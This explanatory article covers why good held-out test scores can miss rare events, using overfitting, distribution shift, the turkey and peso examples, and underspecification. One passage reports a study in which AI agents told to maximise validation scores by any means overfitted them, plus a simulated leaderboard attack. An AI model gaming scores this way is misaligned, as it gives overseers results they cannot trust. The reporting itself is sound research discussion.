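# Black swan events and why held-out test data can miss them

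## What does a good score on held-out data show?

A predictive model is a rule that uses what is known about a case to guess something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay, what a photograph shows, or how many patients a hospital will admit next week. Most now come from machine learning, in which a program searches for a rule that fits past cases. People usually decide whether to rely on a model by testing it on cases that were not used to fit it, and a model that predicts those cases well generally goes into use.

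A high score on held-out data is good evidence for many purposes, but it is much weaker evidence about conditions that the data never covered. These include black swans, the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's term for events that lie outside normal expectations, have a large impact and seem explicable only afterwards.

### Fitting, overfitting and the split

The university textbook *Machine Learning* (Seldin, 2025) begins with a lecturer who wants to predict from homework marks which students will pass the final exam. Last year's marks and exam results are the training data, the cases from which a program builds its rule. One very simple rule is to find the past student whose marks were closest to the new student's and predict the same result.

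This rule makes no mistakes on last year's students, because the closest match to each student in the records is that same student. But suppose one good student failed by accident. The rule has stored that accident along with the pattern, so it will predict failure for every newcomer whose marks are nearest to that student's. This is overfitting, which *Generalization*, a chapter of the free online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, defines as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution (the full range of cases that a source could produce, together with how often it produces each). Curve fitting can overfit in the same way. A polynomial with enough terms will pass exactly through any set of points, provided no two share the same horizontal position, whether or not the points follow a trend.

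A low error on the training data is poor evidence that a model will predict new cases well. The program chose the rule because it suited the training cases, so its error on them tends to understate its error on new cases. A perfect fit does not prove that a model is bad either. Large neural networks can fit even randomly assigned answers, yet when trained on real answers they often predict new cases well.

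The standard remedy is to split the data before fitting. Most cases go into training, and the rest form a held-out test set that is not used until the model is finished. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the model's error but leaves fewer cases for training. Seldin points out that a single held-out case gives an estimate of either 0% or 100% error, while holding out all cases but one gives a good estimate of the error of a model that is useless because it was trained on one case.

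Held-out data can show that a model predicts poorly even if it fits its training data well. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict how children and their households would be doing when the child was 15, using records from birth to age 9. The records held 12,943 columns of information on 4,242 families. With more columns than families, a flexible model could have matched its training data almost perfectly and appeared successful. Hundreds of researchers entered, and on the held-out families even the winning model did hardly better than a simple baseline.

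### What the score guarantees

A model's measured error is the share of held-out cases it gets wrong. It estimates the true error, which is the probability that the model gets a new case from the same source wrong. Nobody can observe the true error, but we can calculate a limit on how far it is likely to be from the measured error.

The argument treats each held-out case as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error. Measuring a model's error then amounts to estimating a coin's bias from n tosses. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 says that the estimate misses by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting that probability equal to d and solving for t gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − d,

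|measured error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2/d) / (2n) ).

This is the one-model case of a more general theorem in Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Take 10,000 held-out cases and d = 0.05. The logarithm of 40 is about 3.69; dividing by 20,000 gives 0.000184, and the square root is 0.0136. The measured error therefore lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error, with 95% confidence. A lecturer who held back only 50 students would face a margin of 19 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and getting it down to one point takes about 18,400. (Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* puts the figure at roughly 15,000, because it guards against a miss in one direction only.)

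Nothing in the formula refers to the model. A neural network with billions of adjustable numbers gets the same margin as a rule of thumb, and it does not matter whether anyone understands how either of them works. That generality explains much of the trust that people place in held-out tests. It rests on three conditions:

- Someone fixed the model before it had any contact with the test cases.
- The cases are independent and identically distributed, or iid: each comes separately from one unchanging distribution.
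- Each case counts simply as right or wrong.

The last condition matters more than it seems to, because Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm, where a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000 Danish kroner and a missed fire costs 3,000,000. If the owner cares about average cost rather than the number of mistakes, the margin with 10,000 cases is roughly 41,000 kroner per case, about twenty times the cost of a false alarm. Sharper inequalities can narrow that range, but a test that measures how often an alarm errs quite precisely can still leave the cost of those errors much less certain.

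The iid condition is the most important assumption here, because "true error" depends on both the model and the distribution that the test cases came from. Suppose the lecturer collected 10,000 held-out students, all of whom had sat the same style of exam. The 1.4-point margin would hold for further students sitting that style of exam. If a new examiner then set a different style of exam, the formula would not apply to it, and data from a million more students who sat the old exam would only make the estimate of error on the old exam more precise.

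### When the distribution changes

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution the data came from and the one the model is used on. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* distinguishes three standard kinds by what changes and what stays the same.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The relation between inputs and answers | A model that learned cats and dogs from photographs meets cartoons |
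| Label shift | How often each answer occurs | The inputs that go with each answer | A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms do not change |
| Concept shift | The relation between inputs and answers | Possibly the inputs themselves | People in another part of the United States use a different name for the same soft drink |

Statisticians rely on the right-hand part of the table. If they know that the relation between symptoms and disease has held steady, they can adjust for a change in how common the disease is. Without some assumption of this kind, they can't correct for the change. The chapter's extreme example is a world in which every animal people used to call a cat is now a dog, and vice versa, while the pictures stay exactly the same. A classifier with 1% error would then have 99% error, and nobody could detect the change by inspecting the incoming pictures.

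Sometimes using a model causes the shift. The same chapter describes a hypothetical lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. The pattern is real, so it would also hold for held-out applicants from the same records. Once the lender starts granting loans based on footwear, applicants notice, and soon they all wear Oxfords without being any more creditworthy.

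### Three ways a test score can mislead

A good test score can be wrong because of leakage, reuse of the test set, or differences between the conditions of the test and the conditions of use. The evidence suggests that some of these problems are considerably more serious than others, although people often discuss them together as failures to generalise.

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases gets into training, or when a model relies on information that won't be available when it makes real predictions. For example, the test set may contain a slightly cropped copy of a training photograph. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, part of the documentation for a data-checking tool, gives the example of images from targeting systems that display aiming marks over the scene. The marks tend to appear once an operator has found the target, so a model can score well by detecting the marks. The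 same page cites a 2022 survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that found leakage in 329 papers across 17 scientific fields.

Leakage also affects language models, whose training data are so large that developers struggle to check what is in them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available models by giving each a few solved examples and one question from a standard test, then letting it keep writing. One of them, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced other questions and answers from the same test in order, in one instance with a typing error from the original. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. When the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong, the model's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four to last. That correction is deliberately harsh, since the model might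 have solved some of those items unaided. The effect also varied between models, and two of the others lost no more than 1.5 points.

Reuse is a subtler problem, because it can arise even when the test cases stay secret. If someone fixes 20 models in advance and scores them all on the same 10,000 cases, the margin of error grows only from 1.4 points for one model to 1.8 for all 20 at once. But if developers use one model's score to help choose the next, the later model depends on the test set, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly, as Allouah and Duchi (2026) explain in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*. Seldin advises judging a dataset by how people have used it rather than by its label. A "test set" that helped to choose the model has become a validation set, the usual name for data set aside for such choices. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warned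 in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that repeated use of this kind can easily lead to overfitting to the held-out data.

In practice, reusing test data has mostly done little damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout and the organisers keep another part back until the end. In the competitions scored by accuracy, even the leading entries' scores on the two parts typically differed by less than one percentage point. The exceptions tended to have flawed splits or tiny test sets, one with only 90 examples. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to compare choosing the training settings on the test set with choosing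 them on separate data. Using the test set raised average scores by between 0.1 and 2.8 points. When they did this for every model, the rankings hardly changed, with only two pairs of adjacent, nearly equal models swapping places across five benchmarks. They tried only 30 random settings at a time, and a more extensive search might do more harm.

Overfitting to held-out data does seem to depend on how hard the developer tries to raise the score. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents carry out machine learning research with repeated access to validation scores. In ordinary runs, the agents' methods were so simple that another agent, given a summary of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), could largely match the results without seeing the validation data. A method that can be summarised so briefly can't depend on many quirks of a particular dataset. When the researchers instead gave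 agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 recorded models scored more than 10% better on validation than on fresh data. Allouah and Duchi simulated an attack on leaderboards that rank models on many criteria at once. The attacker reached a false first place in 95% of trials on average when it saw only detailed results for the leading entries, and in 48% when it saw only new overall records. These were deliberate attacks, and how often the same problem arises in ordinary development is still an open question.

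The third problem is that test data can differ from the data a model is used on, which can happen even without leakage or reuse. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) clearly separates this problem from reuse. It examines SQuAD, a popular test in which models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. On a new version built by the original procedure, models showed no sign of overfitting, despite more than five years of heavy reuse of the original. When the same procedure was applied to text from other sources, scores dropped substantially across a broad range of models. The original score was therefore a good estimate of performance on Wikipedia questions but overstated performance on the other text.

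Some writers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, count an unrepresentative test set as a form of leakage. It is worth treating separately because it needs a different remedy. Developers can remove duplicates, and they can collect fresh cases when a test set has been used too often, but fresh cases from the same source will share whatever was peculiar about that source. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. The two groups would have been easy to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and other ways unrelated to the disease. If the company had set aside a random tenth of its samples for testing, that tenth would have contained the same two groups, and the score would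 have been close to perfect.

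## How can training and test data hide the same mechanism?

The start-up's blood test would have passed because a random split gives the training and test sets the same make-up, including anything that stayed fixed during data collection. A hidden mechanism is a cause or condition that affects the data, is missing from the model, and is the same in both sets.

Machine learning researchers have known about this problem for decades. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat designed learning programs for tasks where the right answer depends on a "hidden context". Lighting can be such a context in image recognition and accent in speech recognition, according to *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments*.

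### A condition that stays fixed

Suppose a model's accuracy depends on a condition that is not among its inputs. The condition can take two values, but it had the same value in every recorded case. However the record is split, the training and test sets both contain only cases with that value. The model therefore fits a rule to what happens under that value, and the test measures the rule's error rate only under that value.

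In use, the model may also meet m1. Its expected error is then

expected error = P(m0) × (error under m0) + P(m1) × (error under m1).

Suppose the model gets 1% of cases wrong under m0 and 90% wrong under m1, and m1 has a 5% chance of occurring. The expected error is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 90%, or 5.45%, but the held-out test gives about 1%.

More test data from m0 would further mislead anyone who took the test result as the error in use. By Hoeffding's inequality, a test on 500 cases has a margin of about six points, which is wide enough to allow an error of 5.45%. With a million cases, the margin shrinks to 0.14 points and appears to rule that error out.

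The gap between the two figures is P(m1) multiplied by the difference between the two error rates, here 0.05 × 89 = 4.45 points. Cases from m0 don't directly measure either quantity. If the model erred on only 2% of cases under m1, the gap would be 0.05 points, and the absence of m1 from the record would not matter. But a large gap can lead developers to pick the wrong model. A rival with 2% error under m0 and 5% under m1 has an expected error of only 2.15%, but it would score worse than the first model on the held-out test.

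A large record can contain no cases from m1, even if m1 has a 5% chance, when M stays the same over long stretches and many cases share one value. Suppose M is set anew each January, with a 5% chance of m1. A ten-year record then has a 60% chance of containing only m0, whether it holds a thousand cases or a billion, because it samples M only ten times. If M instead varied independently from case to case, 10,000 cases would include about 500 from m1. No single year would show the average error of 5.45%, since the model would have 1% error in most years and 90% in a few.

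A condition can appear in the test data and still barely affect the score. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on very little snow, whose owner drives only in a snowy region. If snow made up one test case in a thousand, and the error rates were 90% in snow and 1% elsewhere, the overall error rate would be 1.09%, but the owner would face an error rate close to 90%.

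### The chicken and the turkey

In the chapter *On Induction* of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), the philosopher Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell comments that the chicken would have been better off with a less crude idea of how regular nature is.

In *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*, a chapter of *The Black Swan* (2007), Taleb makes the bird a turkey whose confidence grows with every feeding, so it feels safest just before Thanksgiving, when the danger is greatest. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), he describes a turkey that is fed for 1,000 days and has a "statistical department" that grows more certain of human goodwill each day.

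Suppose that department sets aside 200 of the 1,000 days at random as a held-out test and fits a model to the other 800. The model predicts a feeding every day, and it is right on all 200 held-out days. A random split mixes early and late days, so the department then fits the model to the first 800 days and tests it on the last 200. This is generally a harder test because it can detect a gradual change, such as shrinking meals. The model is again right on all 200 days.

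Both tests miss the turkey's death for the same reason. The farmer fed the turkey on all 1,000 days because it was not yet time to sell it, so however those days are split, neither the training data nor the test data includes a day when it was time. The farmer's plan did not change on day 1,001, since it included both feeding the turkey and killing it.

Records of earlier turkeys would have helped only if the department had treated each bird as one case. Suppose it had records of 20 birds, each fed for 1,000 days and killed on the next. The rule "a turkey gets fed every day" is correct on 99.9% of those 20,020 days, so a department that held out random days and counted mistakes would still be satisfied with it. If it instead checked how each bird's life ended, it would find that the rule failed for all 20.

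Someone who knew why farmers feed turkeys could have predicted the slaughter even without the records. A farmer who raises turkeys for meat recovers the cost of the feed by selling them, so each meal brings the slaughter closer. In Taleb's chapter, the slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher.

### The peso problem

Economists use the term "peso problem" for the difficulty that arises when a background condition never changed during the period on record. *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, 2008) defines it as the effects on inference of low-probability events that do not occur in the sample. The name refers to Mexico, which fixed the peso against the dollar for more than 20 years. Mexican bank deposits paid more interest than American ones, so anyone who judged by the record could think that moving dollars into pesos earned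 extra interest at almost no risk. In 1976 Mexico let the peso float, and it fell by 46%.

Suppose peso deposits paid two percentage points a year more than dollar deposits, and a devaluation would cost the depositor 46%. The extra interest would just make up for the risk if the chance of devaluation were 2 in 46, or about 4.3%, each year. A 20-year record would then have a 41% probability of containing no devaluation. An analyst who fitted a model to some years of such a record and tested it on the others would find a steady profit in both. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) describes the general effect, in which prices that allow for an extreme possibility can make a market look flawed when it is not.

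In such a period, the worse forecaster can also score better on a test. Someone who forecast a 4.3% chance of devaluation every year would score worse over those 20 quiet years than someone who forecast zero. Lewis (1991) studied the same effect in US interest rates from 1979 to 1982. When investors expect a change of policy and the change is slow to come, their forecasts look systematically mistaken in a small sample, even if the expectation was reasonable.

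Many cases do not help if they all depend on the same condition. Taleb's chapter describes large American banks that lent to South and Central American countries and made steady profits for years. In the summer of 1982 the borrowers defaulted together, and by his account the banks lost nearly everything they had ever earned.

Evidence about an event missing from the record can sometimes come from outside it. Burnside and colleagues examined the carry trade, in which an investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates and lends in one with high rates. The trade had been profitable on average. They compared it with a version in which the investor also buys options, contracts that limit the loss if exchange rates move sharply. The protected version earned less after adjusting for risk, as one would expect if part of the ordinary profit were payment for bearing the risk of a rare event.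 They estimated that the event would bring only moderate losses, but at a time when investors would value each dollar unusually highly. They acknowledged that their method can always find values that fit the observed profits, so they made a separate estimate from the stock market, which was similar. The evidence is still indirect and relies on option prices reflecting the danger reasonably well.

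### Markers and missing cases

The way people collect data can leave a marker, a feature that goes with the right answer in both the training and test sets but not elsewhere. *The Perils of Point-Level Train/Test Splits*, an engineer's blog post, describes a model that the engineer's team at the company Atrium built to pick out the investor named in a legal document. The team had a few thousand documents from a few hundred clients. The model was around 90% accurate on held-out documents but below 50% on documents from new clients.

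The team had hoped that the model would rely on context, such as the word "Investor" shortly before a name, but found that it gave the most weight to the names of particular investors. Documents from one client often involved the same investor, and a random split put some of them in training and others in the test. When the team instead kept all of each client's documents on the same side of the split, the test score agreed with the results on new clients.

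The same engineer later worked with a list of 1,000 proteins that are good at breaking through cell walls. Experimenters often try many variants of one design, so a random split would have put near-copies in both the training and test sets. The engineer grouped similar proteins and put each group entirely in one set. In X-ray data, marks that identify a hospital can also appear in both sets.

Splitting the data differently worked at Atrium because the data contained many clients. The blood-test start-up would have needed new samples, because it had none from young patients and hardly any from healthy older men, so no split could separate disease from age. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of testing practice, reports that random splits can give optimistic estimates and represent the conditions of use poorly. It concludes that the right way to split depends on the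 purpose of the test.

Sometimes the cases that would reveal a danger are missing because the danger destroyed them, which is called survivorship bias. Imagine 1,000 investment funds, each with a 5% chance of collapsing in any year, and a database that lists only the funds still open. After ten years, about 599 funds remain, with 5,990 fund-years of history between them and no collapses. A model that predicts that no fund ever collapses will be right on every held-out case, whether the analyst splits the data by fund, by year or at random, because every row comes from a fund that survived until someone compiled the database.

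Taleb argues that where losses are rare and very large, the past looks better than it was, because the surviving funds show few of the bad outcomes. The remedy is to find the records of the closed funds, which can be hard because a failing fund may stop reporting before its worst month. Individual careers have the same problem. Taleb's chapter quotes a remark attributed to Captain E. J. Smith in 1907, that he had never been in an accident worth speaking about. He was in command of the *Titanic* when it sank five years later. A shipping line that judged the risk of shipwreck from the careers of its serving captains would have left out any who had drowned or lost their posts.

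### When people act on the model

A condition can also change because people use the model. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in 1976, and it is now called the Lucas critique. People make decisions partly in response to current policies, so a pattern in past data reflects the policies of that time. If a government uses the pattern to design a new policy, people may change their behavior and the pattern may disappear.

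The usual example is inflation and unemployment. In the decades after the Second World War, unemployment tended to be lower in years of higher inflation, which suggested that a government could create jobs by letting prices rise faster. But the pattern depended on workers and firms not expecting the extra inflation. Once they expected it, they could build it into wages and prices, and the gain in jobs would fade. Held-out data from years before such a policy began would have confirmed the pattern, because people in those years were still living under the old policy.

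In terms of the worked example, the policy is M. The government changes the policy based on the model, so the chance of m1 is no longer 5%. If that change is certain, the expected error is the full 90%. The lender who rewarded Oxford shoes made a similar mistake. The critique does not imply that every pattern breaks when someone acts on it. For example, a better weather forecast may lead more people to carry umbrellas, but it doesn't affect the rain.

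A Ponzi scheme combines several of these problems. The organiser claims to invest people's money but pays earlier investors with later investors' deposits. Suppose an organiser takes $1,000 each from 100 people, promises them $1,200 a month later, and keeps nothing. The organiser then needs 120 new deposits in the second month, 144 in the third, and about 19,800 in the thirtieth. If only 20,000 people are willing to invest in any month, the scheme fails in month 31, when it needs about 23,700 deposits. By then it has made roughly 98,400 payouts in full and on time, without missing any.

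The payouts from a Ponzi scheme are real, and a model fitted to some of them will predict the others perfectly. But all of them depended on new deposits covering what the organiser owed, which the payout record doesn't show. A good record helps to keep deposits coming for a while because it attracts new investors, but their deposits also increase what the organiser will owe. Bernard Madoff kept such a fraud going for well over a decade, through rising and falling markets, until investors in 2008 asked for more money than he had. His clients could reasonably have thought that his returns had been tested under varied conditions, but the supply of new money had not failed until then. An auditor who checked whether the investments existed could have found the problem before the scheme collapsed.

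### Is this only the problem of induction?

One objection is that this is just an old problem in philosophy. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that we cannot justify conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones without arguing in a circle. If we justify such conclusions by saying they have usually been right before, we assume that the past is a guide to the future, which is the point in question. As Bertrand Russell wrote in *On Induction*, "We have experience of past futures, but not of future futures". The turkey's last 200 days were past futures. Russell concluded that experience can neither prove nor disprove the principle of induction, and that we must accept it on its own merits or give up all justification for our expectations.

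*How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* lists several other answers philosophers have given to Hume's problem, including that reasoning from experience is part of what it means to be reasonable, that we can do without induction altogether, and that the circularity is harmless. None has won general agreement. If a hidden mechanism were only a case of Hume's problem, we could not expect a better test set to help.

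No record can rule out every possible change, as the objection says. But Hume's doubt applies equally to all reasoning from experience, so it doesn't help us choose between tests, and in practice there is often a reason to trust one more than another. At Atrium, the training and test documents came from the same clients, and someone could have identified this as the condition that had not varied. Documents from new clients were available, and the model's accuracy dropped by about 40 points on them. Data on closed funds, earlier turkeys and other currencies that have lost a fixed exchange rate can provide the same kind of test.

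Russell's discussion of swans supports this reply. He says that someone who has seen a great many white swans may reason soundly in concluding that all swans are probably white, even though some are black. If that person also knows that colour varies a good deal within many animal species, this is "a fresh datum" and a reason to think conclusions about colour are especially liable to error. Experience can therefore show that some predictions are riskier than others, even if it cannot justify induction as a whole.

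The reply has limits. Any dataset has countless features that never varied, and most of them do not matter. The turkey ate every meal on the same farm, under the same moon and before the same Thanksgiving, and the feeding records alone do not show which of these matters. Working that out takes some knowledge of how the data came about. An analyst who studies other currencies to learn about the peso also has to assume that they resemble it in the relevant ways, which is another inductive inference. If nobody has thought of the condition, or it has never changed anywhere, the analyst has nothing to look up and Hume's objection stands.

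## Why do rules that fit the same data disagree on new data?

The turkey's feeding records fit the rule "a turkey gets fed every day" and the rule "a turkey gets fed until it is ready to sell" equally well. They first disagree on day 1,001, which is not in the records. The same problem arises with much larger datasets and much more complex rules.

### Grue emeralds and the inverse problem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in the 1950s. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and is therefore also grue. If these emeralds support the claim that all emeralds are green, they seem to give the same support to the claim that all emeralds are grue. But the second claim implies that emeralds first examined after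 t will be blue. (No single emerald has to change colour for this to happen.)

Norton (2004) points out in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that people knew long before Goodman that a pattern can continue in more than one way. In arithmetic, for example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Someone who fitted the rule "always prime" to 30 of those values and tested it on the other ten would get a perfect score, but the rule fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Goodman added an argument about language that makes it harder to settle such cases by choosing the simplest rule.

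Taleb describes the statistical version as the "inverse problem". We observe events and have to infer the distribution that produced them. Many distributions can fit the same events but assign different probabilities to events we haven't seen. Suppose a trader has made a steady profit for 1,000 days. One distribution that fits this record gives no chance of a large loss, while another gives a 1 in 5,000 chance each day of losing 10,000 times the usual daily profit. Under the second distribution, the probability of 1,000 days without such a loss is still 82%, so the record hardly counts against it. Yet the trader would lose money on average under that distribution, because the expected daily loss is twice the usual daily profit.

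The problem is worse for rare events, because past samples seldom contain them, and for nonlinear models, because they allow many more explanations of the same data. Taleb says that "the rarer the event, the more theory you need".

### Underspecification

Machine learning researchers use the word underspecification for the situation in which many different models score equally well on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply it to a whole pipeline, meaning the procedure that turns training data into a finished model. Let F be the set of all the rules that a pipeline could return, and let E(f) be the expected error of rule f on the distribution that the training data came from. The rules that are practically tied for best then form the set

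F* = { f in F : E(f) ≤ lowest possible E + ε },

where ε is a difference too small to matter. The pipeline is underspecified if F* contains many rules. This does no harm if they all behave alike in use. It becomes a problem when they behave differently on some other distribution, because the pipeline may return any of them and the held-out score gives no warning, however large the test set.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines underspecification in terms of this disagreement. The definition uses the largest group of models that have low error on both training and validation data but nearly always contradict one another on data from new conditions. The degree of underspecification is the share of all possible models that belongs to this group. Taken literally, the condition is too strict for yes-or-no answers, because three models can't all contradict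 one another about the same case, but it is useful to measure how much freedom the data leave in choosing a model.

Some failures under new conditions happen because the best-scoring model has to use a shortcut, which D'Amour and colleagues contrast with underspecification. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the ink carried real information, and a model that ignored it would have scored worse on those data. Any sufficiently good learner would have used the ink, and would then have had trouble with photographs taken before a doctor had looked at the patient.

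In an underspecified case, by contrast, a sound rule scores as well as the shortcut, but the pipeline may not return it. The start-up with the blood test could have had either problem. If the disease left a clear trace in the blood, a rule based on that trace would have scored about as well as one based on the patients' ages. If the trace was faint, the age rule would have scored higher.

Training the same pipeline several times with different random numbers can show whether the data force the shortcut on every good model. If they do, the copies should all fail in the same way. If the copies have equal held-out scores but behave differently under new conditions, the pipeline is underspecified.

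### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues show how this can happen with a standard model of epidemics. They generate the data from the same equations that they then fit, so the form of the model is exactly right and the forecaster only has to find two numbers. The model divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infected (I) and the recovered. The transmission rate b is the number of people whom one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Then

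dS/dt = −b·S·I/N  and  dI/dt = b·S·I/N − I/D.

At the start of an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (b − 1/D)·I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate b − 1/D. We can therefore estimate b − 1/D from early case counts, but not b or D separately, because many pairs of values give the same difference.

For example, b = 2.2 with D = 0.5 gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does b = 0.25 with D = 20. With either pair, infections double about every three and a half days. In a city of a million people that starts with ten infections, both pairs predict a little over 160 infected people after two weeks. A forecaster who fitted the model to some of those days and tested it on the rest would get an excellent score with either pair.

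The peaks are very different. The number of infected people stops rising when S has fallen to N/R, where R = bD is the number of people whom one infected person infects at the start. To find how many people are infected at that moment, we can divide the second equation by the first, which gives dI/dS = −1 + N/(R·S), and integrate from S = N down to S = N/R. The share of the population infected at the peak is

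1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

| | Short infection | Long infection |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate b, per day | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| Infectious period D, in days | 0.5 | 20 |
| Early growth rate b − 1/D, per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| R = bD | 1.1 | 5 |
| Share infected at the peak | 0.4% | 48% |
| Infected at the peak in a city of a million | about 4,300 | about 478,000 |

If a health service prepared for the first peak and the second occurred, more than a hundred times as many people would be infected as it expected. The forecast can depend on the fitting program's arbitrary first guess. When D'Amour and colleagues varied the starting value of D, the program produced a wide range of predicted epidemics that all fitted the early data.

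Forecasters could eventually tell the two versions apart from later case counts, because growth slows once enough people have caught the disease. But in the short-infection version this happens only as the peak approaches, when the forecast is much less useful. Forecasters who advise governments deal with the problem earlier by using other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

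### Models that differ only by chance

The epidemic model has two unknown numbers. A neural network can have millions or billions, so more rules can agree on the test data and differ elsewhere. By 2018 researchers had measured the effect on simple artificial tasks. Experiments with ordinary language and photographs followed in 2019 and 2020, using networks that are small by today's standards.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to decide whether one sentence implies another. All the copies learned from the same sentence pairs. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting values of a small classifier on top of BERT. On the 9,815 pairs of the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about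 2.1 points for 100 models on a test of this size. This is larger than the 1.2-point gap between the best and worst copies, so the test gave no good reason to prefer one copy to another.

The researchers then tested sentence pairs for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. The shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" share every word but describe different events. On pairs that swap subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Across the wider category of pairs where word overlap misleads, it ranged from 5% to 55%. Guessing would have scored 50%. On pairs where the shortcut works, every copy scored at least 93%.

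These results suggest that nearly all the copies relied on word overlap, though to very different degrees. But all 100 seemed to share one weakness that did not depend on chance. When the first sentence was passive, no copy got more than 4% of the misleading pairs right.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical genetics. A genetic risk score adds up the small effects of many variants in a person's DNA. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so variants in such a group carry nearly the same information, and researchers usually keep one to represent the group. The team built 1,000 scores to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different set of representative variants. The scores did about equally well on British people whose data weren't used in the fitting, but their results varied much more among people in the same database whom the team classed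 as "non-British".

The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. A score's rank among the British participants therefore barely predicted its rank among the others. One likely reason is that a chosen variant may only lie near the one that affects eye pressure, and people in another population may not inherit the two together as often. The usual software for choosing representative variants gave a slightly better score than random choice for the British group, but not for the other group.

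The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices). The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of them, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pairs of copies gave different answers for 51% of pictures showing familiar objects in unusual settings, compared with about 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

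The average fall of 56 points on pixelated photographs is much larger than the differences between the copies. Random choices in training explain why some copies did worse than others, but the poor performance of all of them must come from something they shared, such as their design or a lack of pixelated pictures in training. Changing the random seed covers only a small part of F*, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge, so their figures probably understate how much equally good models can differ.

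Held-out scores can still be of some use in predicting performance under new conditions. BiT, a larger classifier in the same study, scored 86.2% on ordinary photographs and 55.5% on pixelated ones, clearly better than the smaller models on the first test and much better on the second. It had trained on far more images, which may account for both results. But among copies of the same design with nearly equal scores on ordinary photographs, those scores gave little or no indication of which copy would do best on damaged pictures.

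Testing the copies on one new condition and keeping the best one would not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network mathematically and showed that two randomly generated copies can have the same error on ordinary data but respond differently when the inputs change. A small, carefully chosen change can triple the error of one copy and hardly affect the other, and a different change would triple the error of the second copy. These are worst cases, and real changes in conditions may do less harm.

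### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A higher held-out score does not necessarily mean a model has found the mechanism behind the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with planetary motion, where the mechanism is known. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on held-out solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

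The team then trained the network a little further to predict the force of gravity on a planet. They gave it the true force for 1% of the positions in our solar system and checked its predictions for the rest. A network that had learned something like Newton's law should have needed few examples, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them, but this network's predictions were poor. In a larger version of the experiment, a program searched for the formula that best described the network's force predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three did not include distance. When the team gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

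The experiment shows that the network could predict orbits extremely well without having a single law of gravity that it could apply to a closely related question. The strange formulas are not evidence that the network contains five rival laws, because a program that must find a formula for bad predictions will produce an odd one.

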